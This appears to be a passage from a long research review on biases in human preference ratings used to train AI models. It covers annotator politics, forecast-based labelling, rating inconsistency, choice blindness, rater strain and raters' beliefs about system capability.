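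How much raters like an output may also affect who they think wrote it. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, asked 50 people to describe software they wanted built. Each person then rated, from 1 to 10, how well two unlabelled lists of features matched their idea. GPT-4 wrote one list, and a freelance expert who was given an hour wrote the other. The lists that people thought a human had written averaged 8.52, and those they attributed to AI averaged 7.38, but GPT-4's lists actually scored about 1.1 points higher than the experts'.

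The survey asked for ratings before guesses about authorship, which fits the idea that people liked a list first and then credited it to a human. However, anyone who expects humans to do better work would reasonably guess that a human wrote the better list, without wanting that to be true. Some people may also have suspected who the author was while reading and let that affect their rating. Hymel and Johnson didn't randomly vary either liking or belief, so their data can't show which came first. The belief was also about who wrote the list, not whether the list was correct.

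### How much of this is an effect of preference

To isolate the effect of preference on predicted correctness, an experiment has to randomly vary what raters like or want, keep their evidence and prior beliefs the same, and ask for the probability that an AI answer is correct. None of these experiments does all three, so we can't tell from the published evidence on AI outputs whether the effect exists or how large it is.

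Steyvers and colleagues asked raters how likely an answer was to be correct, but varied wording and length. Experiments on sycophancy varied agreement, which people like, but agreement is also evidence of correctness to anyone who already holds an opinion. These experiments also measured trust, usefulness or perceived bias instead of the probability that an answer is correct. The mismatched texts in Hosking and colleagues' attention check come closest to isolating the effect of liking, because the mismatch should make raters like a text less without changing whether it is true. Some crowdworkers may still have taken the mismatch as a sign of a faulty system.

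Liking an answer could plausibly make raters more confident that it is correct, since Mayraz found that people with money at stake forecast the prices that would pay them more. But confident wording makes an answer seem both better and more accurate, so a developer's data could show raters giving high probabilities to the answers they like even if liking an answer never made them believe it.

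## Asking raters to predict what other raters will say

Paid annotators can lean heavily to one political side. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) recruited 117 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, without political quotas, and 66% were Democrats. This matters because annotators' ideology can affect their labels, as it did when people labelled the stance of political texts in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, a preregistered Dutch experiment with an American replication.

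A developer could recruit raters equally from each political party, but would then need several people for every item. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, propose asking each rater to predict what the other raters will answer. A Democrat who knows that Republicans see a text differently can allow for this, so her prediction alone might represent both parties. The method only works if she knows the other party's views fairly well and doesn't overestimate how much others agree with her (the false consensus effect).

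### Democrats and Republicans forecast each other's labels

Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 1,590 Americans (810 Democrats and 780 Republicans) through Prolific. Participants read short political statements, such as a claim that more guns mean less crime, and scored each one from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). The instructions defined "argument", so a participant could disagree with the claim about guns and still score it 1.

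The statements were posts from an online debating forum, not AI outputs, and Jakobsen and colleagues chose them because Democrats and Republicans judged them differently. In a pilot, 20 people from each party judged 14 statements, and the parties' scores differed significantly on six. The first experiment used all six with 1,260 participants, and the second used the four most divisive with 330. The main results cover those four, two of which support typical Democratic positions (on the minimum wage and the death penalty) and two typical Republican positions (on abortion and gun control).

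After scoring the statements, participants in the first experiment predicted the average score that about 1,000 participants, half from each party, would give. They answered with a range, and a randomly chosen half of them could earn a bonus for accuracy.

### Paying for a narrow range

The bonus followed the *Most Likely Interval rule*, which Schlag and van der Weele introduced in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals* (2015). If W is the width of the range as a share of the whole scale, then

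payment = (1 − W)^g if the true average lies inside the range, and 0 otherwise

g = (1 − γ)/γ

The researcher sets γ between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ penalises wide ranges more. Jakobsen and colleagues used γ = 0.5, which makes g equal to 1, so a correct range earns 1 − W.

Suppose a participant thinks the average is probably around 0.6. She thinks a range 0.2 wide has a 60% chance of containing it, one 0.3 wide a 75% chance and one 0.5 wide a 90% chance. Her expected payments are 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, so she does best with the range 0.3 wide. She should also place the range over the values she thinks most likely, because moving it elsewhere would lower her chance of being right without raising the payment.

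With γ = 0.5, she will always pick a range that she thinks is at least 50% likely to be right. Let P be the probability she gives to her range, and p the extra probability per unit of width that she would gain by widening it slightly. At the best width, the gain from widening equals the loss, so p(1 − W) = P. If her belief has a single peak, each further bit of width adds less probability than the last, so the rest of the scale can hold at most p(1 − W):

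1 − P ≤ p(1 − W) = P, and therefore P ≥ 1/2

Schlag and van der Weele prove in general that anyone who is neutral or averse to risk will choose a range that she believes has at least a γ chance of containing the right answer. Risk-averse people choose wider ranges, so a wide range can reflect risk aversion as well as uncertainty. Jakobsen and colleagues used the midpoint of each range as the person's forecast. This is reasonable unless her belief is lopsided, in which case the midpoint may differ from the average she expects.

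### How much the party gap shrank

In the first experiment, the parties' median scores differed by 0.15 for the Democratic arguments and 0.14 for the Republican arguments, while their median forecasts differed by only 0.02 and 0.01. In the second experiment, their scores differed by less, 0.05 and 0.10, and their forecasts differed by 0.01 for both sets of arguments.

The improvement is smaller if one compares means. In the first experiment, the gap in means fell from 0.10 to 0.03 for the Democratic arguments and from 0.12 to 0.03 for the Republican ones, and the remaining gaps were statistically significant. Forecasts varied much less from person to person than scores did, with standard deviations of about 0.15 instead of about 0.3. Measured in standard deviations, the party gap fell by a little under half, from 0.36 to about 0.2.

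Participants could have closed the gap just by answering near the middle of the scale every time. To check whether they had, Jakobsen and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to forecast Democrats' and Republicans' scores separately, then averaged the two forecasts. Participants expected each party to score its own side's arguments higher, so they weren't just choosing 0.5.

The bonus made no clear difference. It raised forecasts for the Democratic arguments by 0.02, which was not quite significant, and left those for the Republican arguments unchanged. But the bonuses totalled only £129, about 20 pence for each person who could earn one. Larger sums might have had more effect, although Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found in an online comparison of payment methods, described in the blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, that elaborate payment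 rules don't always produce better data than simply asking. Payment may also do little to improve forecasts when people lack information, and Jakobsen and colleagues, unlike Engelmann and Strobel, didn't show participants what others had chosen.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

Two groups can give the same forecast and both be wrong. The table shows the mean scores and forecasts in the first experiment.

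| | Democrats' own scores | Republicans' own scores | Everyone's own scores | Democrats' forecasts | Republicans' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic arguments | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Republican arguments | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For the Democratic arguments, the average forecast was about 0.58, below the true average of 0.67. Both parties would have come closer if they had repeated their own scores. Republicans scored these arguments at 0.62, lower than Democrats did, so allowing for the other party should have raised their forecast, but they forecast 0.56. Forecasts were also too low in the second experiment, averaging 0.57 when the true average was about 0.70.

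The separate forecasts in the second experiment help explain this. Participants exaggerated how reluctant Republicans would be to accept the Democratic arguments, which lowered the combined forecast. On the Republican arguments, they exaggerated the bias of both parties, guessing too low for Democrats and too high for Republicans. These two errors roughly cancelled, so the forecasts for those arguments were accurate on average.

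The average score, treated above as the right answer, may itself be wrong. Jakobsen and colleagues selected only statements they judged to meet the definition of an argument that participants were given. If they were right, the correct score was at or near 1, and both parties' own scores for the Democratic arguments were closer to it than their forecasts were. An accurate forecast has to account for other people's mistakes, so a participant who recognises an argument but expects many others to miss it should forecast a low score.

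The same would happen with the two answers about ibuprofen. If 65% of raters will choose B because it is friendlier, the perfect forecast is 65%, even though B is wrong about the drugs. Asking for forecasts may reduce a bias that divides raters into camps, but it can't correct one that nearly all of them share.

### When a few forecasts beat a few labels

Forecasts can still be useful when a project has few raters, because they vary less than raters' own answers. Jakobsen and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1 to 50 participants and compared each sample's average with the average score of all participants. With fewer than 19 participants per statement, forecasts came closer on average than participants' own answers. When everyone in the sample belonged to the same party, this held up to about 40 participants. Most labelling projects collect one to five labels per item, a range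 in which forecasts seem to have the advantage.

The figure of 19 pools all four arguments, however, and a rough calculation shows how much it hides. Let s be the standard deviation of people's own scores, f that of their forecasts and b the fixed error in the average forecast. With n raters drawn evenly from both parties, the expected squared errors are

own scores: s²/n

forecasts: b² + f²/n

Adding raters reduces the random part of each error but does nothing about b. The two are equal when

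n = (s² − f²)/b²

For the Democratic arguments, s is about 0.28, f about 0.15 and b about 0.095, so the break-even point is about six raters. For the Republican arguments, b is close to zero, so forecasts are more accurate at any realistic number of raters. Averaging the squared errors over both kinds of argument gives a break-even point of about 16, close to the published figure of 19.

| Raters per statement | Democratic arguments: typical error of own scores | Democratic arguments: typical error of forecasts | Republican arguments: typical error of own scores | Republican arguments: typical error of forecasts |
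|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These numbers are approximate. The published standard deviations are for each participant's average over two arguments, which varies less than a score for a single argument. The calculation also assumes that both arguments in a pair have the same true average.

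By the same calculation, guessing 0.5 for every statement, without asking any raters, would have been closer overall to the true averages than six raters' own scores or two raters' forecasts. The true averages for the two kinds of argument were 0.50 and 0.67, so any method that kept its answers near the middle would do well. With three or more raters, forecasts beat the constant guess, so they contained some information. But the forecasts for the two kinds of argument were only 0.08 apart, while the true averages were 0.17 apart, so about half of the difference was lost. This compression could do much more harm on items whose true averages ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

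Jakobsen and colleagues also suggest that AI systems will learn more easily from labels with less variance, but they did not train a system to test this. Labels that are all close to 0.5 have very little variance, but a system could learn very little from them.

The choice of statements matters here too. Jakobsen and colleagues expect forecasts to make little difference on items that don't divide the parties. Forecasts might even make things worse if raters imagine a disagreement that doesn't exist. For example, one statement dropped after the pilot said that gay marriage is acceptable and that forbidding it is discriminatory. The two parties didn't differ significantly in whether they considered it an argument, although with 20 people per party, the pilot could only reliably detect a large difference. A Democrat who assumed that Republicans would refuse to call it an argument would forecast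 too low an average.

### Predicting what offends another group

Weerasooriya and colleagues had already tested whether people can predict the labels given by people with different politics. Their pilot drew mostly Democrats, so they set quotas and recruited 753 Democrats, Republicans and Independents. For 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, these annotators said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive people with other political identities would find it. Like the debate posts, the comments were written by people.

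Weerasooriya and colleagues took each group's majority answer on every comment and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. They report how well each group's predictions matched the other group's actual labels. Predictions are only worth collecting if they match those labels better than the predicting group's own labels do. These are the results for the 1,110 comments that weren't selected by topic.

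| Group whose offence is predicted | Group predicting | Match using the predictors' own labels | Match using their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |

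The average is 0.39 in both columns. Overall, annotators matched another person's group no better when they put themselves in that person's place than when they gave their own opinion.

On 600 comments that mentioned abortion, some groups matched another group's labels less well when they tried to predict them than when they gave their own opinion. Independents and Republicans agreed moderately about what offended them, with a kappa of 0.36. Kappa fell to 0.15 when Independents predicted Republicans' labels and to 0.18 when Republicans predicted Independents' labels. They seem to have expected a difference that mostly didn't exist. Raters could make the same mistake with the gay marriage statement.

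Annotators can also agree closely on a prediction that is wrong. Republicans and Independents largely agreed about which abortion comments would offend Democrats (0.57), but their predictions matched the Democrats' own labels no better than chance. A developer without Democratic raters would have seen consistent predictions and had no reason to doubt them. Careless labelling by the Democrats may partly explain the mismatch, because their labels on these comments didn't match any other group's labels either. On the ordinary comments, where the Democrats' labels look more reliable, the pattern was similar but weaker. Democrats and Independents agreed at 0.49 about what would offend Republicans, but their predictions matched the Republicans' actual labels at only 0.37 and 0.35.

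Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these data in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, comparing individual raters as well as majorities. Independents predicted each party's ratings better than the other party did. On a scale like kappa's, agreement with individual Democrats' ratings was 0.18 for Independents' predictions and 0.14 for Republicans'. Agreement with individual Republicans' ratings was 0.16 for Independents' predictions and 0.13 for Democrats'.

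These scores are low, but so was agreement within each party, at 0.18 among Democrats and 0.14 among Republicans. An Independent's guess about a Republican's label was therefore about as accurate as using another Republican's own label. When members of a group disagree this much, nobody can predict an individual member well, so a low score is weak evidence that the predictor misunderstands the group.

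Which party is worse at predicting depends on the analysis. Weerasooriya and colleagues concluded that Republicans struggled most to understand others, whereas Pandita and colleagues concluded that Democrats did. The first conclusion is based mainly on majority votes about the ordinary comments, and the second on the whole collection, including the comments about guns and abortion. Most of the group differences that Pandita and colleagues found were no larger than random groupings of raters would often produce.

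Pandita and colleagues suggest that a project with little money might hire slightly more Independents, because they agree relatively well with everyone. They add that this would backfire when offensive comments use coded language that only the targeted group recognises, because a rater who doesn't notice the insult can't predict that it will offend someone else.

### Using forecasts with AI outputs

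A developer using Jakobsen and colleagues' method has to know what divides the raters, because the instructions name the groups whose labels the raters must predict. For posts about gun control, political party is an obvious choice. For the two ibuprofen answers, raters could be divided by medical training, age or patience with long texts. Jakobsen and colleagues accept that their method can't deal with a bias that nobody has identified.

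A first test would need only one more slider in a study like *PRISM-X* (2026), which examined personalised AI models. Each participant rated conversations with four models on sliders from 0 to 100, for how much they liked the conversation, how engaging it was and how likely the model was to be personalised to them. These sliders record people's own reactions. The extra one would ask for the average rating that other participants would give, and researchers could check that prediction once they had collected the ratings.

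A fuller test would use randomly chosen pairs of AI answers instead of pairs known to divide people. Each rater would choose an answer and then forecast each answer's share of the vote. Some payment schemes for questions without an answer key combine these two reports. Researchers would then compare three estimates of the final vote: the choices of a small group of raters, the same group's forecasts, and the average past vote for similar answers. Including some questions with known answers would also show how often an accurate forecast of the vote points to the wrong answer.

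## What shapes the stated preference itself

The tests described so far compare a rater's beliefs with her preference, as recorded by a click or a rating. Either may be a poor record of what she likes. She may have no view on answers A and B and pick one because she can't continue without choosing. Or her view may depend on something nobody asked about, such as how capable she thinks the chatbot is.

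Unstable preferences make the tests less sensitive. Suppose each extra point of liking goes with an extra 0.5 points of stated probability, but only 60% of the variation in stated liking is stable and the rest is random noise. The estimated slope will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a developer will underestimate the link. If the unstable part instead comes from a passing mood that raises both a rater's liking and her stated probability, the developer may overestimate the link.

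### Ratings with no preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same happens when people rate AI outputs, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine ratings. They sort responses into four types by how much each reveals about the rater's values, from nothing to a good deal. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people talked to language models and scored the replies. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

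| Type of response | What produces it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
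| Measurement artifact | She misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | She holds a view, perhaps loosely | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency checks to tell these apart. A developer can ask about the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's judgements on several items that involve the same value. These checks wouldn't catch a rater who always takes "better" to mean "friendlier", because she would choose the friendlier answer every time. They also wouldn't catch preference-driven distortion, because a rater who always believes the answers she likes is consistent too.

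### How inconsistent raters are

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had responded to nearly identical prompts. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But they matched the pairs only on the prompt. Of the 136 pairs, only 65 had the same reply in both cases, and only 44 had replies from the same model. A rater can reasonably give different scores to different replies, so the 20% figure is a poor measure of how unstable raters' preferences are.

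The 44 exact repeats are better evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, partly because the coding rules had the coder ask whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Some of the swings in score could also come from comparison with other replies. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to the same opening prompt, so a greeting might get 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside a better one.

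Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the repeats whose scores differed, so their breakdown can't show how often raters are stable. The small three-day retest described earlier is more informative about that.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are, so the items aren't AI outputs. They chose three pairs of requests they judged equivalent and compared each person's two ratings. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

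The two reactor requests may not be equivalent, though. The first had an average harm rating of 80 and the second 65, while the averages within each of the other two pairs were almost the same. If people had answered at random, the reactor averages would have been close too, so either the wording swayed many people in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests.

### What a consistency filter may wrongly remove

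Ghafouri and colleagues then tested the effect of discarding the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms. The majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests, and average harm ratings rose. The more consistent half of the raters had given harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. If the two halves are equal in size, discarding the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the 13-point difference as the effect of filtering.

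For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much the rater's scores varied across at least five different requests, and compared this with a random baseline for the same rater. Their filter counted raters whose scores varied a lot within a theme as inconsistent. But it didn't use repeated items, and requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so some of the variation may reflect real differences between requests.

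Suppose two people rate the harm of five requests about self-injury. One is from a parent asking which household objects to lock away, and another is for instructions. The first rater gives 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, a variance of 14. The second gives 10, 20, 60, 90 and 100, a variance of 1,304. The second rater may have read the requests more carefully, but the filter would be more likely to remove her. Without her, the average harm rating rises from 75 to 94.

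The personal baseline adjusts for raters who use more of the scale, but it probably doesn't solve this problem. A rater who judges by topic alone, giving every self-injury request 95 and every investing request 5, varies far less within themes than across them, while a rater who judges each request on its details may vary about as much within a theme as across themes. The filter would therefore tend to keep raters who judge by topic and drop those who judge the details. This could explain at least part of the finding that "inconsistent" raters are more permissive, since raters who judge the details would give low scores to harmless requests on alarming topics.

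Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether the filter might exclude a particular group. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that it doesn't, though it may still exclude careful readers. They also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. Removing many raters at random would flip some close votes too, so the 18.6% of verdicts that flipped should be compared with the share that would flip under random removal.

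A developer could avoid the problem by repeating some items exactly and filtering raters on those alone, but this would still remove some honest raters. A person who chooses A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be reasonable. If the developer discards everyone who is torn, only people with strong views remain, and the data will make the public look more certain than it is.

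### Defending a choice one did not make

*Choice blindness* experiments test how well people know their own choices. A person picks one of two options, and the experimenter secretly hands her the other one and asks why she chose it. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with AI outputs. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each read 20 short conversations with two replies and selected the better one. A new page then showed a single reply under a heading saying that they had selected it. On ten of the 20 items, participants had to explain their choice. On four of those ten, the page showed the reply they had rejected. It carried no A or B label, and participants couldn't go back to compare.

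Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose a reply about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page swapped in the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing the line about brightness.

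Not everyone who kept quiet was fooled like this. Language models, with some manual checks, sorted the explanations by which reply they described:

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 71 |

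Participants clearly defended a choice they hadn't made in 21% of swapped trials. In another 35% they defended their actual choice, perhaps from memory and without reading the page closely. Nine people who had never objected described the manipulation when Wu questioned them afterwards, so some participants noticed the swap but didn't mention it. Wu counted a swap as undetected if the participant criticised the swapped reply without saying it was the wrong one. The replies could also share much of their wording, which would make a swap easy to miss. The true rate of blindness is therefore probably well below 91%.

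The experiment suggests that many participants had little attachment to their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely more than chance, so many of the pairs were probably close calls. Wu argues that unstable labels of this kind enter training, but the experiment doesn't show this. Participants had clicked before the replies were swapped, which doesn't happen in ordinary labelling, and a developer would train on that click.

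The results matter more for written justifications, which developers sometimes request to check that raters are thinking or to learn what drove a choice. Explanations of undetected swaps were no shorter and took no less time to write than explanations of real choices, so neither length nor writing time would reveal a made-up reason. A rater who says she chose B for its accuracy may be describing how B looks to her now that she believes she chose it. This is another reason to treat the clinicians' explanations on MedArena as weak evidence of why they preferred an answer.

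They may matter for stated confidence too, though Wu's participants gave reasons rather than probabilities. If a rater states her confidence on a page that shows only the chosen answer, she may judge how good that answer looks and forget how close the comparison was. An experiment could test this by asking half the participants for their confidence before the swap and half afterwards. If people were equally confident in replies they had rejected, their confidence would be weak evidence about the choice itself. Until then, it seems safer to ask about confidence while both answers are still on the screen.

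Choice blindness may also change preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who wrongly believed they had chosen a face tended to favour it in later choices. In others, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These results support the idea that people adjust their views to fit a choice they think they made. Zafar looked for this effect among students and mostly didn't find it. Neither the face experiments nor the voting experiments involved AI outputs.

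### What people say they value and what they reward

A developer might try to avoid relying on unstable clicks by asking people directly what they want from an AI system, as PRISM did. Before seeing any replies, its participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including being factual, safe, creative and helpful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 replies from 21 models.

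They compared replies to the same prompt by the same person and estimated how much each feature of a reply added to its score. They then let this weight depend on the person's priorities:

weight on a feature = average weight + γ × stated importance of the matching quality

If people reward what they say they value, γ should be positive. Whether Chen and colleagues found this depended on how they measured the qualities. They first used features a computer can count, such as numbers and capitalised words for factual content, and cautious phrases for safety. With these measures, the average γ over the seven qualities was 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so people's stated priorities were almost no help in predicting what they rewarded.

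They then replaced these counts with other participants' opinions of each model, so a model scored high on factuality if other people had perceived its replies as factual. On this measure, the average γ was 0.93 and clearly above zero. When they mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing the importance of safety with a model's reputation for creativity, the average fell to −0.06. People who say they care about a quality do give higher scores to models that others see as strong on it. The countable features were poor measures of what participants had in mind, since a count of capitalised words, for example, doesn't show whether a reply is true.

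Length, which the survey did not cover, had the largest effect on scores. Among replies to the same prompt, after adjusting for which model wrote them, a reply one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual. Someone who values accuracy and takes length as a sign of it will score long replies higher without contradicting her stated priorities. But participants reported these perceptions after the whole conversation and only for the reply they had scored highest, so they may have liked a long reply first and judged it accurate afterwards.

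Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even in later conversations, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The relative importance they assigned to the seven stated priorities added no detectable information about how they weighed length. Chen and colleagues' rules for spotting requests about length missed around four in five of them, so the size of the link between requests and weighting is uncertain. But a developer who wants to know whether a rater is biased towards long answers should probably ask her about length rather than try to infer the bias from her views on accuracy.

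PRISM also asked participants why they had chosen their favourite reply. People who said they chose a reply for a quality usually also rated it highly on that quality, with a standardised association of 0.55, but the association between their stated reasons and the matching countable feature was only 0.01. Participants gave their reasons and quality ratings in the same sitting, which would strengthen the first association even if they made up both after the fact. Like Wu's explanations, these reasons seem to describe a person's impression of the chosen reply better than the cause of the choice.

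A person's stated priorities also did little to help predict her choices. A general model with no personal information correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies. The most useful personal information, her written feedback from other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed reliably in how much they rewarded length, but Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to estimate any one person's taste accurately.

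### Do strained raters prefer different answers?

Raters' preferences might also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that immediately comfort the user, validate her feelings unconditionally and postpone practical advice. They propose a plan for testing this, but say they have no direct evidence that it happens to raters who compare AI answers. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom report disturbing content, low pay and little support.

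If strain made raters favour comforting answers, it would shift the labels as a whole. Suppose that strained raters produce 20% of the labels, and that strain raises their chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of labels favouring that answer then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because the errors all go in one direction.

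Shared conditions would also reduce the number of independent opinions. If raters work in groups of n and their labels have a correlation of ρ within a group, that number is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The average shift stays at 3 points, but a developer has much less information to measure it with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among raters of AI outputs.

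Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters. It is that the longer raters work with distressing content, the more they will prefer validating answers. Testing this would require records that only the companies have. The other predictions are about the answers that trained models give. For example, a model affected by strained raters should be unusually comforting when a user is in distress, but not when a user asks for the population of China. This would be weak evidence, since a company may have deliberately trained its model to be comforting.

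The planned pilot is even further from testing the hypothesis. It would collect answers to 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training, so the pilot can't show how human strain affects labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it only as a test of whether their proposed measures of comfort and validation are reliable.

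A more direct test would have raters judge the same pairs after a randomly assigned batch of either distressing or neutral items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest such experiments and note that they would need ethical review. A company could start with a gentler experiment, randomising when raters take breaks and comparing their choices before and after.

### When beliefs about an AI system change what people prefer

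A rater's beliefs can also shape her preference, as when she prefers an answer because she thinks it is correct. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies people's beliefs about how capable the system being trained is.

In their main example, one car takes a short road along the edge of a cliff and another takes a longer road inland. A person who expects the trained car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road because it saves time, while a person who expects it to drift across lanes should prefer the inland road. Both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, so their choices differ because of their beliefs about how the car will drive, not their values.

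Earlier models of RLHF assume that people judge only the rewards in the clip they see, or that they judge each action as if the system will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the labeller expects:

P(prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A₁ − A₂)))

Here A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions in each clip are compared with what the system would do on average, assuming it later behaves as the labeller expects. The number k measures how reliably she picks the clip she thinks is better.

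Suppose a clip shows a system making a risky move and stops before the outcome. The move leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, while a safe alternative is worth 0. A labeller who expects the system to win 90% of the time values the risky move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under a logistic choice model with k = 2, she prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. A labeller who expects the system to win 40% of the time values the same move at −0.2 and prefers it with probability 40%. If the trained system really wins only 40% of the time, the first labeller has trained it to favour a move that is worse on average than the safe one.

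Dandekar and colleagues tested how much such mistakes could matter by simulating an agent crossing a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and a simulated labeller had a belief about how often. The table shows the agent's average total reward after training, so higher is better.

| Labeller's belief about random moves | Agent makes 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
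|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When half of the agent's moves were random, a labeller who expected only 10% to be random taught the agent to walk too close to the cliffs, and it earned −10.91 instead of −7.36. But when 10% of the moves were random, a labeller who wrongly expected none did better than one who was right. The simulated labellers were programmed to follow the formula, so the table shows what would happen if people labelled this way but isn't evidence that they do.

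Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random person from the crash group was more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either.

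Dandekar and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on AI systems that randomly change what raters believe and then measure what they prefer, but their analysis weakens the evidence. They recruited 259 people and analysed 138 of them (46 per group), after removing people who failed attention checks and a few more at random to make the groups equal. They also kept only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. This filter is risky because the videos may have changed which answers people felt confident about, in which case the remaining answers no longer come from comparable groups.

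The crash video may also have changed people's choices by reminding them how dangerous driving is, without changing their opinion of the car. To check this, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 score the replies for how safe they made the car sound. The scores were lower after the crash video, which suggests that it did change beliefs about the car, but a general worry about accidents could have affected both the replies and the choices.

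If the effect is real, it can link liking to belief without any distortion. A developer could then also improve preferences by correcting beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limits, or showing them examples of its current behaviour as training goes on. They stress that these examples must be representative, because showing only the best ones would manipulate the labels.

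Nobody appears to have tried this with chatbots, but the same design would work easily. Raters could first see a chatbot answer ten other medication questions, with half of the raters randomly assigned to see mostly correct answers and the rest mostly wrong ones. They would then choose between two accurate answers about lisinopril and ibuprofen, one that tells the patient what to take and one that sends him to a pharmacist. If the raters who had seen mostly wrong answers chose the pharmacist answer more often, their doubts about the chatbot would have changed which answer they preferred.

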